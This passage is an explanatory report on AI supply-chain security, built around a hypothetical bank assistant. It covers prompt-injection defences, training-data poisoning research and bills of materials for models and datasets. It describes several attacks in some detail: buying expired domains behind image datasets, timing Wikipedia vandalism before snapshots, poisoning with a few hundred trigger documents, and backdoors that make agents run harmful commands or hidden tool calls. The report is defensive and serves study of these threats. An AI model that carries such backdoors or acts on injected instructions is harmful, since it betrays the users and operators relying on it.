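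David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If a bank's assistant reads an email from a stranger, it should lose any tool that the bank would not let the stranger use. The assistant's balance tool should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model, so that no text the model reads can make the tool open someone else's account. The bank could also require customers to confirm each payment on a separate screen. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest considering a check that a model cannot make significant security decisions without a human.

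These limits make the assistant less useful. If it loses its payment tool whenever it reads a supplier's invoice, it cannot pay invoices without human help, and the bank may have wanted it for that task.

Output checks help where the bank can state in advance which outputs are acceptable. Ordinary code can verify that a payment is below a limit or that an answer contains no other customer's account number. But it cannot verify that the model approved a CV for good reasons, because approval is one of the permitted answers. The recruiter would either need someone to read the CV or have to accept some manipulated results.

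Labels and filters can make attacks less likely to succeed. David C cites Microsoft's finding that marking external text makes injection harder, but gives no success rates for any defence. Even a high rate may not be enough. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

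For 100 attempts, this comes to about 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure could be higher. A parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection however many times an attacker tries.

Attackers usually have to refine their methods, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs, and responding to failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack. David C also distrusts products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection. If the bank cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

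### Is AI just software?

Booth and colleagues write that AI systems share much of the risk of other digital systems but also bring new risks. People who think existing rules are enough can cite the attacks on PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which familiar precautions would have stopped or made much less damaging. They can also note that David C's main remedy, restricting a program's powers, is the old principle of least privilege.

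The October attack on LiteLLM supports both points. The company gave its AI agents a token with owner permissions, although they only needed to propose code changes. A narrower token would have limited what the thief could do, as well as the damage if someone had misled an agent through prompt injection.

The opposing argument is that some risk remains even after a developer has followed every rule. Using parameterised queries throughout an application deals with SQL injection there, but restricting an assistant's tools only makes prompt injection less harmful, because someone can still mislead the assistant within those limits. The assistant's owner has to decide how much of this risk to accept, and reconsider whenever the assistant gains a new tool.

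The history of SQL injection partly supports both sides. The attacks began in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and are now rare. Optimists can take this as evidence that developers eventually adopt good rules. But those developers had a complete fix to adopt, and none exists for prompt injection. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

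The first position is right about packages, credentials and access rights, and the second about the text a model reads. A bank with a limited budget should probably secure its packages, credentials and access rights first, because the remedies are known and attackers are already exploiting the gaps. It should not assume that the assistant will then be safe to connect to every account.

### Source code written by AI

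AI tools also write some of the ordinary code around a model. Booth and colleagues treat this code the same as code written by people, because they assume that producers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before use. The bank therefore doesn't have to work out who or what wrote each line, which would be difficult when a programmer edits a tool's suggestions.

Higher error rates in AI-written code would not by themselves undermine this choice, since the bank should check all its code anyway. The assumption would be doubtful if reviewers and scanners missed a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code than in human-written code, or if the tools produced code faster than anyone could check it. Coding agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because they may read bug reports and web pages from strangers while they work, and a hidden instruction in one of these could influence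 the code they propose. Recording the code's origin is therefore useful even if the same review rules apply to all of it, because a reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a change can also check what the agent read.

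## Can training data be checked like a supplied component?

Training data shapes a model's behaviour much as source code shapes an ordinary program's, so a producer has as much reason to check its data as its code. But data is much harder to check. Anyone who can post on a public website may end up contributing to it, usually without the producer knowing who they are. There is also too much of it for anyone to read. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 13 billion weights needs about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute without a break about 1,500 years.

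### What practice PW.3 asks for

PW.3, the new practice in NIST's AI profile, covers the data for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning a model. (Aligning means training a model to behave as its developers intend.) It has three tasks:

- PW.3.1 (high priority): analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it, and reduce the risks as necessary.
- PW.3.2 (medium): track where the data came from when the producer knows this, and document which data have no known origin.
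- PW.3.3 (medium): include adversarial samples in the training and testing data.

Under PW.3.1, Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the data's integrity and any known provenance, then choosing suitable methods to analyze and clean the data, such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking. They set no threshold, such as a minimum share of poisoned documents that a filter must catch. An anomaly detector would probably flag a page of random characters but miss a well-written false claim, and a producer could complete the task whether or not the detector caught the problem.

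PW.3.2 allows training data of unknown origin. This is normal for web text, though most software buyers would be alarmed by a library of unknown origin. Booth and colleagues still see a security benefit in recording which data has no known origin. Without that record, a list of datasets in an SBOM for AI would be misleading.

The adversarial samples in PW.3.3 are inputs designed to make a model fail. For the bank's assistant, they could be documents with hidden instructions, each paired with an answer that ignores those instructions. Such samples prepare a model for attacks after release, but they don't reveal whether anyone has poisoned the rest of the data. The samples could also be harmful, so Booth and colleagues recommend testing them and controlling their use.

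### The joint guidance on AI data security

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published more detailed advice in May 2025, together with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) sets out ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources, and record the data's path in a signed log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
2. Use hashes to detect changes in storage or transit.
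3. Sign the original data, and have anyone who revises it sign the revision.
4. Process the data on trusted, isolated infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
8. Protect privacy, for instance by replacing personal details with realistic fake ones.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
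10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Most of these steps would also suit an ordinary database, such as one for payroll. The first three matter most for poisoning, because they help a producer establish that a model learned from the intended data.

The guidance then covers three risks, one of which is the data supply chain. Data from outside may be bad on arrival, or someone may alter it later. NSA advises checking and signing each dataset on arrival, and stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. It also urges buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens that promise, since a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign it.

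Another risk is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning and deliberate falsehoods. The NSA recommends detecting anomalies, cleaning the data before every training run, and combining several different models so that the sound ones outvote a poisoned one. Combining models helps less if they were all trained on the same poisoned web pages.

The third risk, drift, can occur without an attacker. The data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data, and its accuracy falls. For example, customers might start asking the bank's assistant about a type of account that did not exist when the model was trained. Retraining on recent data is the usual fix, but somebody has to check the new data.

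NSA suggests using speed to tell drift from poisoning, with slow changes pointing to drift and abrupt ones to an attack. This test is weak because one of NSA's own examples of drift, an upstream system switching from miles to kilometres, would cause an abrupt change. A backdoored model can also perform normally for months, until someone supplies the trigger.

### Unchanged data and sound data

A hash can show integrity in the narrow sense that the data has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the data was trustworthy at that point. The definition of integrity that NSA quotes from the US intelligence agencies' data lexicon covers both, so a reader could easily take a matching hash as proof of both. If an attacker changes the right answer in the one-weight model's data from 6 to 8 before the producer computes the hash, the hash will match the wrong data.

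Many image datasets lack even the narrow kind of integrity. Their publishers release a list of links with captions, because distributing the images would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. Whoever downloads the dataset gets whatever each link leads to that day. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same links.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 a year spent on expired web addresses, at 2023 prices, would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. The researchers bought a few expired addresses, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, 1,000 altered images made a model misclassify a chosen picture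 60% of the time. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

The remedy is to publish a hash with each link and discard any image that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers, six datasets added such hashes, although three newer datasets came out without them. The check discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or compress images, so most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons.

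Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots that everyone can verify, but the text may already be bad when a snapshot is taken. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, so an attacker has to edit an article shortly before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, though editing limits and bans would reduce this. Hashing the snapshot afterwards would only show that it hadn't changed since, vandalism included. Volunteers revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so it would help to hold the snapshot back for a day and apply their corrections.

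A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash and no volunteers watching every page. The NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, and advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it for now. A bank with a small, specialised model can feasibly avoid such data, but the producer of a large language model hardly can, because it gets most of its text from the web.

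### Why a percentage limit gives false comfort

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the data an attacker controls. On that view, larger datasets are safer, because an attacker must plant more documents to reach the same share. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

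The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights (with about 20 tokens of text per weight in the main runs). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean ones. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by comparing how unpredictable the models' text was with and without the trigger.

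The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, the share is:

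420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The table shows how many poisoned documents of this length a producer would allow if it tolerated poison in up to 0.001% of its tokens.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents allowed by a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
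| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit would probably protect the smallest model, since even 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. For the largest model, it would allow six times as many as the attack needed. A standard meant to limit poisoning should therefore set a maximum number of documents, though the right number depends on the attack.

Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Gibberish output is a nuisance, but less serious than theft. Souly and colleagues did not test how an attacker would get 250 documents into a producer's data, or whether backdoors survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a real assistant goes through. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

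### What researchers found in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how planted text might get in through comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. Using simulated comments, they then estimated how many would survive when software extracted the pages' text (71.9%) and how many of those pages would pass a standard set of quality filters (5.5%). Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt succeeds:

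3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000, which automated posting could manage. The estimate may be too high, because some sites block bots in ways the researchers could not see, and other producers may filter differently. The filters removed most of the pages, but they were designed to detect low quality, not poison. Pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

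Whether the poison's effect survives later training seems to depend on what the poison teaches. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion weights with text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest ones less than 15%. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that made AI agents run a harmful command. It survived clean fine-tuning and safety training, and was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion weights. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples often draw on a model's general opinions but almost never contain a backdoor's trigger.

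This more dangerous backdoor also needed far more poisoned documents. The main experiments used roughly 500,000, or 0.1% of the training text. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in one version of the attack, its success rate fell from 20% of test prompts to 1.4%, even with 32 tries at each prompt. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In its 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and backdoors became common only from about 1,000. So 250 is not a universal threshold, and a producer cannot assume that a smaller number is safe.

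### When clean data strengthens the poison

One remedy in the NSA guidance is to add clean data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. According to the guidance, this works only when the poisoned samples are few. But the extra clean text did not help even when only 250 of hundreds of millions of documents were poisoned. The runs in *SilentCall* support the same conclusion.

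Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on both sets, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

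Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could predict German, and the model tends to link German to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which makes the name the better predictor. The model then responds to the name wherever it appears, even in a request for a short story.

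The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models, though the same pattern appeared in an image classifier. If it holds more widely, it undermines the assumption that a component will have the same flaws after installation as it had during testing. That is usually true of a software library, but a dataset that seems harmless in a trial run may create a backdoor once a producer mixes it with clean data from another source.

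### Training data written by other models

Producers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that other models generate. This data can still carry poison, even though it may seem safer than web text because the producer knows exactly where it came from. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned web text, the strange strings disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

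Synthetic data has its own problem, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on them sometimes develops a preference for cats too, even though a reader would find no reference to cats in the data.

Filtering training data does not reliably stop a teacher model from passing its preferences to a student model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of task, using both fixed rules and a language model to remove references to the teacher's favourite animal. Preferences still passed to the student in all eight, though unevenly. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *You Didn't Have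 to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of other text, and rose by about 18 percentage points even when that text contradicted it.

A preference for a particular animal is harmless, but in other experiments models have passed on harmful behaviour in the same way. Researchers disagree about how far the danger extends. Most of the evidence involves a teacher and student that started as the same model, and results are mixed when the two started as different models. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk is lower for producers who train all of a model's weights.

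Provenance records are more useful for model-generated data than for web text, because the producer can record which model wrote each dataset and test that model directly for unwanted behaviour, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests. There may also be a way to examine the data itself. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found traces of the teacher model's hidden bias in the changes that its data would make to a model's weights. They call this promising for audits, but it is not yet an established check.

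### What filters, signatures and records can do

A filter hinders poisoning mainly by forcing the attacker to supply more poisoned documents. If it catches 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must get 2,500 into the data being filtered, and if it catches 99%, 25,000. Producers can tolerate some false alarms, since losing one clean document in a thousand barely shrinks the dataset. Evasion is a harder problem, because attackers can run publicly available filters on their own text before posting it and can write poison that reads like ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly everything. NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and wants producers to provide evidence of how well their filters work, such as test results.

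Signing a dataset protects it between the check and the training run and identifies who vouched for it. Signing is most useful when someone has examined the data. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on 3,000 sample conversations written by its own staff, two colleagues can read them all, and a signature then records their judgement of the data. A signature on a trillion tokens of web text mostly records that the file is the one the producer collected.

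Provenance records are often too coarse to prevent poisoning. A record may correctly name a respectable newspaper's website as the source of a page but not show that a stranger wrote the comments below the article. Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

The records become more valuable after something has gone wrong. If investigators identify a poisoned website, a producer with good records can find out which of its models learned from it. To do this, the producer also needs the data itself, since the website may have changed by then. Booth and colleagues suggest that producers consider storing their training data securely, and note that reviewing it later can help find the root cause of a flaw. But storing everything is expensive and may conflict with privacy or copyright obligations.

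The bank can therefore check its own fine-tuning data much as it would check a supplied component, but it depends on the producer for the data behind the original model. It can ask how much of that data has no known origin, which models wrote the synthetic part, and how the producer tested its filters. It will still not know whether the data is clean, and inspecting the finished weights for backdoors is also difficult. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to limit what a model can do, for example by restricting its privileges and having a person confirm risky actions. The bank already needs these limits against prompt injection, and they work the same way whether the harmful instruction came from a customer's email or from a web page in the training data.

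## What should a bill of materials for an AI system list?

When researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned data, the bank needs to know whether its assistant was trained on it. For ordinary software, an SBOM makes this kind of question easy to answer. A vulnerability warning names the affected component and versions, and a company with an SBOM for each product can search them for that component. Defenders could not do this during Log4Shell.

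A search like this can find a poisoned dataset or tampered model only if the SBOM lists datasets and models in enough detail to match them to a warning.

### The minimum for all software

The 2026 edition of the minimum elements, which CISA and its partners published on 29 July, has 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date, the tool that generated it and whether that happened before, during or after the build. The other eight describe each component:

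- name
- producer
- version
- identifiers
- hash value
- hash algorithm
- licence
- dependency relationships

A search depends mostly on the identifiers. A common one is the package URL, a standard string that gives a package's source, name and version. Two companies that use package URLs will list the same package under the same string, even if one calls it "PyTorch" and the other "torch library".

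The 2021 edition required an SBOM to list only a product's direct dependencies. An SBOM should now also list the dependencies of those dependencies, at every level, so that a customer who does not find a component in it can conclude that a flaw in that component does not affect them. SBOM authors should also state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, and they should issue a new SBOM with every release.

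For AI systems, CISA suggests that the contents of "model cards" and "data cards", which describe a model or dataset, may also be useful, but the 2026 edition adds no fields for them. It also lets authors leave out files that contain no code, and weights files and datasets contain none. A producer could arguably meet the minimum by listing the assistant's Python packages and nothing about its training data.

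### The G7's 50 elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies work with the European Commission, published its minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" on 12 May 2026. They are voluntary and supplement the minimum elements for all software. The group outlined the idea a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ANSSI, the French agency, credits its Italian and German counterparts with negotiating the text (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

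There are 50 elements in seven clusters. The table compares them with CISA's 17 fields.

| Cluster | Elements | Similar to an ordinary field | New | Examples of new elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | 10 | 0 | – |
| System | 9 | 4 | 5 | Data flow, intended application area |
| Models | 13 | 7 | 6 | Description (with lineage), training properties |
| Datasets | 10 | 5 | 5 | Provenance, sensitivity |
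| Infrastructure | 2 | 1 | 1 | Link to a list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | 0 | 4 | Security controls, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | 0 | 2 | Security metrics, such as robustness |
| Total | 50 | 27 | 23 | |

The split depends on which fields count as ordinary. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), a machine-readable version of the list, links 31 elements to general SBOM fields, partly because it treats timestamps, descriptions and web links as ordinary. By either count, more than half of the list applies ordinary fields to models and datasets.

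Some of these fields change meaning when they are applied to AI systems. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component, so that customers can tell apart components with the same name. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several producers for a model, because one company may have trained it and another fine-tuned it. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to run. The G7 definition also covers a component "largely derived" from another, which describes a fine-tuned model well. Such a model can run without the original file, but it may have inherited the original's faults.

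Three of the new elements matter most for tracing a compromised component. Lineage records which earlier models a model came from, including any whose outputs it learned from. Training properties record how the producer trained and fine-tuned the model. Dataset provenance records who contributed the data, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic data.

The G7 text places a model's lineage under "model description", together with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, rather than in its own element. An author could therefore mention the base model in the middle of a paragraph, where a search tool might miss it. Also recording the base model as a dependency relationship avoids this problem.

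### An SBOM for the bank's assistant

Suppose the software firm builds the bank's assistant on an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets. The firm fine-tunes this base model on 3,000 conversations written by the bank's staff and 20,000 from a public dataset of customer-service dialogues. Its SBOM for AI might contain these entries:

| Element | The firm's model and data | The base model and its data |
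|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The firm's own model number | Package URL with the exact revision downloaded |
| Model producer | The software firm | The base model's producer |
| Model hash value | SHA-256 of the fine-tuned weights | SHA-256 of the downloaded weights |
| Model description (lineage) | Fine-tuned from the base model | Unknown |
| Model training properties | Supervised fine-tuning, with the settings used | Link to the model card, which names the methods only |
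| Dataset name | Staff conversations; public dialogues | "Web text" |
| Dataset identifier | The bank's file number; package URL | Unknown |
| Dataset hash | SHA-256 of each dataset | Unknown |
| Dataset provenance | Bank staff; volunteers on a public site | Unknown beyond "public web" |
| Dataset sensitivity | No real customers' data in the staff conversations; public dialogues not checked | Unknown |

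The firm can fill in nearly everything about its own work, and it can identify and hash the base model because it has the file. But it cannot tell from the weights what data the base model was trained on, or whether some of that data came from another model. Only the base model's producer could supply those entries, and even the producer may not have all of them.

If the firm used a hosted model instead, it would have no access to the file and would have to mark the hash as unknown, as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises.

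Other elements describe the assistant as a whole. Under system data flow, the firm would record that a customer's question passes through a filter to the model, that the model receives documents from the bank's database, and that it can call the balance tool. This information would help the bank judge how much damage a compromised model could do, though it would not help anyone recognise one.

### When a component turns out to be compromised

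Suppose the base model's producer announces that an intruder replaced the weights in its Hugging Face repository for two days, and publishes the hash of the bad file. The software firm searches its SBOMs for the base model's identifier and finds that the assistant uses it. The firm then compares the published hash with the hash of the weights it downloaded. If they differ, the firm used a good copy and can tell the bank so the same day.

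If the hashes match, the assistant was built from the tampered model. An SBOM that listed only the finished model would have produced no match, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hash. The firm needs the entries for the base model, and so does the bank if it wants to search its suppliers' SBOMs without waiting for each supplier to call.

The bank can then withdraw the balance tool or switch the assistant off while the firm rebuilds it from a clean copy. Fine-tuning may not have removed the intruder's changes, since some backdoors survive it.

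Now suppose the maintainers of the public dialogues find poisoned conversations in one revision of their dataset. The firm can again use the identifier to find the assistant, and the hash to check whether the assistant was trained on that revision. Fine-tuning the clean base model again without those dialogues would take fairly little compute. However, a match is easier to miss in this case, because if the firm removed a few duplicates before training, the hash of its edited copy will differ from the published one. The SBOM should therefore list both the original and edited datasets and record that the second derives from the first. The G7's element for dataset dependencies can hold this information.

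The SBOM helps least if the poison was in the web text used to train the base model. The firm never knew what data the base model's producer used, so searching the SBOM for the poisoned website or dataset finds nothing. With ordinary software, the customer could take the lack of a match as a sign that the product is unaffected. Here the SBOM lists the base model's data as "unknown", so the firm can see that it shouldn't draw that conclusion and has to ask the producer. If the SBOM's author had left the field blank or omitted the base model's data, the assistant would have looked safe.

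### Models and datasets in CycloneDX and SPDX

An SBOM is only searchable if it follows a format that tools can read. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for software packages and now also cover models and datasets. CycloneDX is also an official standard, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7.

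In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, recommends identifying each model by a package URL that includes the exact repository revision, because many models have no ordinary version number. A "pedigree" section lists the model's ancestors. Each ancestor is a full component with its own identifier, so software can follow a chain of fine-tuned models back to the original.

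A bill of materials can describe a dataset in a few lines inside the model's entry or list it as a separate component. The OWASP CycloneDX guide recommends the separate entry for security purposes because it can record the dataset's own origin and attestations. The short form suits private data. In the guide's example, a fictional health company names its patient dataset, marks it as private and gives a link that only authorised people can open.

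SPDX 3 divides its fields into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets. The AI profile has fields for the type of model, area of use, energy consumption, limitations and compliance with standards. Typed relationships connect the entries and can record, for example, that a model was trained on a particular dataset. To conform to the AI profile, each AI package must have exactly one relationship that gives the licence its author concluded applies.

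Neither format has a natural place for every G7 element. OWASP CycloneDX acknowledges several gaps in version 1.7:

- The fields for a model's inputs and outputs hold only the type of data, such as text. The G7 element also asks for details such as how much text the model can take in at once.
- The field for the training approach takes one of five values, although producers usually train a language model in several stages by different methods.
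- The metrics section covers performance on benchmarks. It was not designed for the G7's security metrics or for operational figures such as uptime.

Authors can put much of the missing information in custom properties, which are name-value pairs. The guide proposes standard names for some of these properties, but a tool that doesn't support a name cannot do much with its value.

SPDX 3.0 has no profile for outside services or for hardware, which the G7 includes under infrastructure. In February 2026, Karen Bennet, who co-chairs the SPDX group on AI and datasets, presented a test version of the next release, which adds profiles for both (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). The services profile is meant for cloud systems, where a list of packages is not enough, so it should suit hosted models better than the existing profiles.

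### How complete the records are

Hugging Face is the easiest place to check what producers document, because its models are public. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how complete an SBOM for AI would be if it relied on this documentation. From 2.9 million models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran an OWASP tool that turns each model's public information into a CycloneDX file. They did not fill any gaps by hand.

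Every file contained the structural fields that CycloneDX requires. Information about the models was much less complete, and entries on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were scarce or missing. A buyer who asked only for a valid CycloneDX file might therefore get little information about the model's limitations or safe use. Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which could miss information in a linked research paper. That information would still be of little help to the software firm, because its own search tools would miss it too.

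The entries needed to trace a compromised component are often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covered 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets in the site's searchable labels and only 29.6% named a base model. Some of the others had no base model because their producers trained them from scratch, but training from scratch is too expensive to explain most of the missing labels. For most models, a search by label therefore could not show whether they descended from a tampered one.

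The most popular models appear to do better. Of the 500 most downloaded in January 2026, 498 had a model card and 425 an explicit licence, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Across the whole site, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of models. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters.

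A model that has a card may still be poorly documented. In a manual review of 500 cards, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68% gave no information about the training data and about 85% omitted the training process. Producers tend to document what helps others run or compare a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% included the model's architecture, computing needs and test results, while over 80% had nothing on how to interpret the model's behaviour.

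All these studies measure whether information is present, which is easier than measuring whether it is true. For example, the official CycloneDX guide's sample entry for the model Qwen-7B gives a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. A completeness check would count both fields as filled, even though the score lies far outside the interval. Someone apparently built the interval around the 95% confidence level instead of the score.

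The studies also leave out hosted models whose weights are private. Their producers may keep better internal records, but customers usually cannot see them.

### Secret data

Many producers treat their choice of training data as a trade secret, and some may fear copyright lawsuits. If a standard required full disclosure, they would probably leave those fields blank.

But SBOMs do not have to be public. CISA expects authors to share them with the people who need them and allows access controls. An author may also withhold an entry, but should say so and give customers a way to ask about it. The base model's producer could keep its full list of datasets private, search it whenever a warning appears, and tell the bank whether the model was affected.

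This arrangement works only if the producer searches promptly and answers honestly. The bank can reduce the risk by writing a deadline for answers into its contract, but it has no contract with the producer of a free open-weight model. CISA also says that customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if it withholds essential information, which might give the bank a reason to choose a different base model.

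### Free text and the cost of filling it in

Software can compare two hashes or package URLs exactly, but it cannot reliably determine whether "web text collected in 2024" in one SBOM refers to the same data as "our crawl of public sites" in another. Many of the new G7 elements are likely to be filled in with descriptions like these, and the suggested entry for several is a link to a document.

Identifiers, hashes and relationships let software find affected products, and descriptions help people decide what to do about them. An author with little time should therefore fill in the identifiers, hashes and relationships for every model and dataset before writing any descriptions. The G7 text does not set this priority and treats all the clusters except metadata as equally important.

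CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* reports that Daniel Bardenstein, whose company makes tools for such lists, was concerned about how easily organisations could implement the G7 guidance. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, questioned the guidance's title, saying that it lists types of data that could be useful but "These aren't the minimum elements." A supplier may give up if it treats all 50 elements as a minimum, or fill in only the easy ones if it notices they are voluntary. Customers can avoid both outcomes by specifying which elements they require.

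Automation can reduce the work of compiling a bill of materials. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that collects information from the systems developers already use to manage training, then has a language model write the remaining parts of an SPDX file. The training records should be reliable, since those systems log settings and data files as they use them. The language model's text needs checking, because a plausible guess about a dataset's origin is worse than "unknown". The tool's developers had not yet tested it in a company.

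### Changes after release

An SBOM describes a system at one moment. That is usually enough for ordinary software, because a change requires a new build, which should trigger a new SBOM. An AI system can change without a new build. The bank's staff may add documents to the assistant's database every day, and the provider of a hosted model may replace the model without changing its name. Dmitry Raidman, another maker of SBOM tools, told CyberScoop that, by his estimate, the G7 guidance covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, but that it does not adequately deal with what happens at run time.

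The firm could partly solve this problem by generating an SBOM whenever its model registry or a dataset changes, instead of waiting for a software release. CISA warns that cloud services change so often that new SBOMs could overwhelm both suppliers and customers, and suggests that customers fetch a current snapshot through an API when they need it. For the document database, a record of who may add documents and a log of additions would be more useful to the bank than a list of every file, which would soon be useless.

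According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon*, the project planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. The new version can also record an AI agent's declared behaviour, meaning which tools it may call and where a person must approve its actions, and what the agent has been observed to do. A bank could compare the two records and investigate if the assistant had called a tool that was not on the list. But the observations only cover periods when someone was monitoring the agent, and the format cannot ensure that this monitoring takes place.

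### Autonomy and the limits of a list

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it makes decisions by itself. The group recognised that this would help people assess the impact of a compromise, especially for AI agents, but decided against a separate element, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, such as through safety requirements.

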